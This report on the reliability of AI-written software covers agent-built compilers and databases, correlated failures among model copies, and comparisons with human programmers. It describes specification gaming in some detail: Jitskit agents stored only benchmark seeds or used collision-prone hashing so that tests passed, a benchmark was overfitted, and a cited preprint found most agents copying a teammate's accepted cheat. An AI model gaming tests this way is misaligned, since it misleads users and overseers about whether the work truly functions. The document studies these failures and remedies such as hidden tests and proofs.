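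The following month Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a C compiler that 16 Claude agents had written in Rust. It had about 100,000 lines and cost roughly $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed about 99% of the tests in several standard suites, but it relied on the existing compiler GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code. One of the first outside reports was that on some computers the compiler couldn't find the standard files it needed for "Hello, world", the program that beginners write first. Carlini also found that the agents' later changes often broke working features.

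A compiler is an unusually good task for agents because they can test it thoroughly. People have spent decades writing test suites for C, and GCC provides the right answer for almost any program. When the compiled kernel failed to start, Carlini used GCC to compile most of its files and the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel then worked, the new compiler must have miscompiled one of the files now compiled with GCC. Agents building something new would not have a reference like GCC.

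Even with all this help, the compiler passed only 99% of its tests, which is far from bug-free. The failures exposed bugs that were easier to fix than those no test had revealed.

Later projects have had similar problems. *SpecDB* (2026) describes a database that an AI agent wrote along with its tests. The database passed all the tests but failed on realistic workloads. The agent spent most of the session fixing these failures and then making the database faster. An agent that misunderstands the task can repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

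Cockroach Labs, a database company, reports better results from software it sells. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes how its AI agents divided the work into roles such as planning, coding and review. In five months they processed over a million lines of code, and developers had to undo only seven changes. However, developers usually fix a bug without undoing a change, so the seven reversals can't be used to calculate a defect density. The company also chose to publish this account itself.

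### How a program can pass its tests and miss the purpose

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a key-value store and keep trying to make it faster. A key-value store is a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about twelve rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. It had passed all its correctness tests, but a human reviewer was suspicious and looked at the code.

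The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small number called a seed, instead of using real data. The agent had noticed this, so its database stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on request. The database always gave the right answers in the tests, but it would have been useless for real data.

One specification in the paper shows why this saved so much time. It calls for 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes, with a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. A database that stores the values themselves has to keep most of them on disk, which is much slower than memory. The seeds take up only 4 gigabytes, so they fit in memory.

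The trick can't work for arbitrary data. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes but only 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds, so most values have no seed that reproduces them. More tests of the same kind would never have revealed this, because they would all have used values that had a seed.

Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, later told the story at a conference. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) writes that the agent had stopped storing data, which is nearly right, though it did store the seeds. Stoica and his colleagues say this happened because nobody had written down that the database must store whatever users give it, and because the test data was more predictable than real data.

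Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well on a measure without achieving its purpose. It doesn't require intent to deceive. The agents kept the fastest version that passed the tests, and breaking an untested rule is often the easiest way to make a program faster.

Another Jitskit database found each record from the last few binary digits of its key. With eight slots, for example, keys 3 and 11 both go to slot 3. The keys in the test data were consecutive numbers and there were enough slots for all of them, so no two keys shared a slot. With most real data, the database would sometimes have returned the wrong record without warning.

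Liu and colleagues responded by recommending unpredictable test values and adding an AI auditor that looks for such tricks and writes new tests. The improved system built databases for 18 specifications, and all of them passed their tests and outperformed the best existing database they were compared with. But *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) then reports that Jitskit, used on other hardware, produced a database that lost updates. If a counter stands at 5 and two users each add 1 at the same time, such a database may read 5 for both and store 6 twice, losing one addition. In another run, the researchers found a bug in the handling of simultaneous operations only when they inspected the code themselves.

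Hidden tests can reduce how much an AI agent tailors a program to the tests it can see. *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes how Luu had an agent spend a month speeding up a program that searches for text patterns. The agent tailored the program heavily to the public benchmark until it learned that there was also a hidden one. It then made more general improvements, and the program did reasonably well on the hidden benchmark.

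A proof is a stronger remedy where one is possible. For a key-value store, the theorem would be that it returns the last value saved under a key, whatever that value was. No one could prove this for a database that stores only seeds. Agents have already worked under a proof requirement on lean-zip, the verified compression library. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that they made it faster through repeated changes while Lean rechecked the proof each time. In one benchmark it compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program in Rust, though other libraries were faster than both.

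### Can copies of an AI check one another?

AI companies can run thousands of copies of a model at low cost, so they could have some copies check the others' work. This helps less if the copies make the same mistakes.

Suppose several copies of an AI model check the same code, and each misses 20% of the bugs. If the misses were independent, five copies would all miss only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the bugs. But if no copy can recognise 10% of the bugs, the copies will together miss at least 10%, however many there are.

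John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same assumption about people in 1986, in the experiment where 27 versions of one program often failed together. Students at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification without cooperating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment.

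The programs were good, and six never failed. If the rest had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on two inputs. The students hadn't copied from each other. Some of the hard inputs involved awkward geometry, and different students made different mistakes on them.

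The six AI agents tested in LSCBench tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If they had succeeded independently at their measured rates, all six would have failed on about 107 of the 450 tasks, but they all failed on 252. All six succeeded on 19 tasks, which would almost never happen if their results were independent. As with the students, the main reason is probably that tasks differ in difficulty, but the models may also have learned the same bad coding practices from the same public code.

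Using different models still helps. Claude Fable 5 secured 113 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol secured 111. They had 62 in common, so 162 tasks, or 36%, were secured by at least one model. To benefit from this, someone has to know which of the two programs is secure.

Copies of a single model seem to add much less. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Claude Code tried each of the 48 tasks five times. An average attempt succeeded on 86.7% of the tasks, and 87.5% had at least one success in five. If the attempts had been independent, practically every task would have had one. Instead, the agent failed all five times on six tasks and almost never failed on the others. (Some of the six may have had faulty tests.)

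The same model did better with SecGent, the paper's own method, in which the model evaluates the code it has written. With SecGent, 93.3% of attempts succeeded. A model that has to check its code systematically can therefore catch some mistakes that it doesn't catch by simply trying again.

Copies of an AI may also fail to object to a problem they can see. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, added a trick for passing a test to a program, marked the trick as approved, and had Claude Code work on the program 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the trick. Mawer was responding to a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The two results differ on whether cheating spreads, but neither suggests that agents will reliably correct each other unless told to.

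*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues in general terms that three AI judges with similar training may reduce random error but do little about behaviour that all three reward. Proof checkers, memory checkers and real attacks have less of this weakness because their results don't depend on what a model has learned to rate as plausible.

### How AI compares with human programmers

Nobody seems to have compared AI agents and professional programmers on large programs with the same specification, budget, tools and review. One reason is the amount of work required. Suppose the human programs contain ten bugs on average and the AI programs eight. If bugs occur independently, researchers would need about 35 programs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each program took a person two to seventeen weeks, the estimate for the MirrorCode program, writing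 the human programs alone would take 70 to 600 weeks. The researchers would also have to find nearly all the bugs.

It is also unclear what equal conditions would mean. In the SusVibes tests, Fable 5.1 spent about nine and a half minutes and $3.36 on an average task. That would pay for about two minutes of work by a programmer who costs $100 an hour. If both sides had a week, the AI could write the program many times, test every version and have other models attack it. The benchmarks mostly measure a single attempt, so they may underestimate what an AI could do with the budget a person would get, unless its attempts all fail in the same way.

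Some older experiments compared people with and without an AI assistant. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), two of these, by Perry and colleagues and Sandoval and colleagues, reached partly conflicting conclusions about security. The assistants in both studies only suggested code for a person to accept or change, so the results provide little evidence about agents that write whole programs.

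*Not All Agents Are Equal* uses field data to compare changes written by agents with changes written by people in the same projects, and follows the code after developers accept it. Comparing changes within the same projects keeps the projects' standards the same for both groups. But developers may give agents easier tasks or check their work more strictly, and either would make the agents look better than they are.

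Agents can write code much faster than people can review it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October 2026 Ars Technica report on a study which found that companies produced more code without finishing more software, because human review could not keep up. A reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours for the million lines that Cockroach Labs' agents handled in five months, so keeping up would take about twelve full-time reviewers. A company can hire them, let agents do most of the reviewing, or ship unreviewed code.
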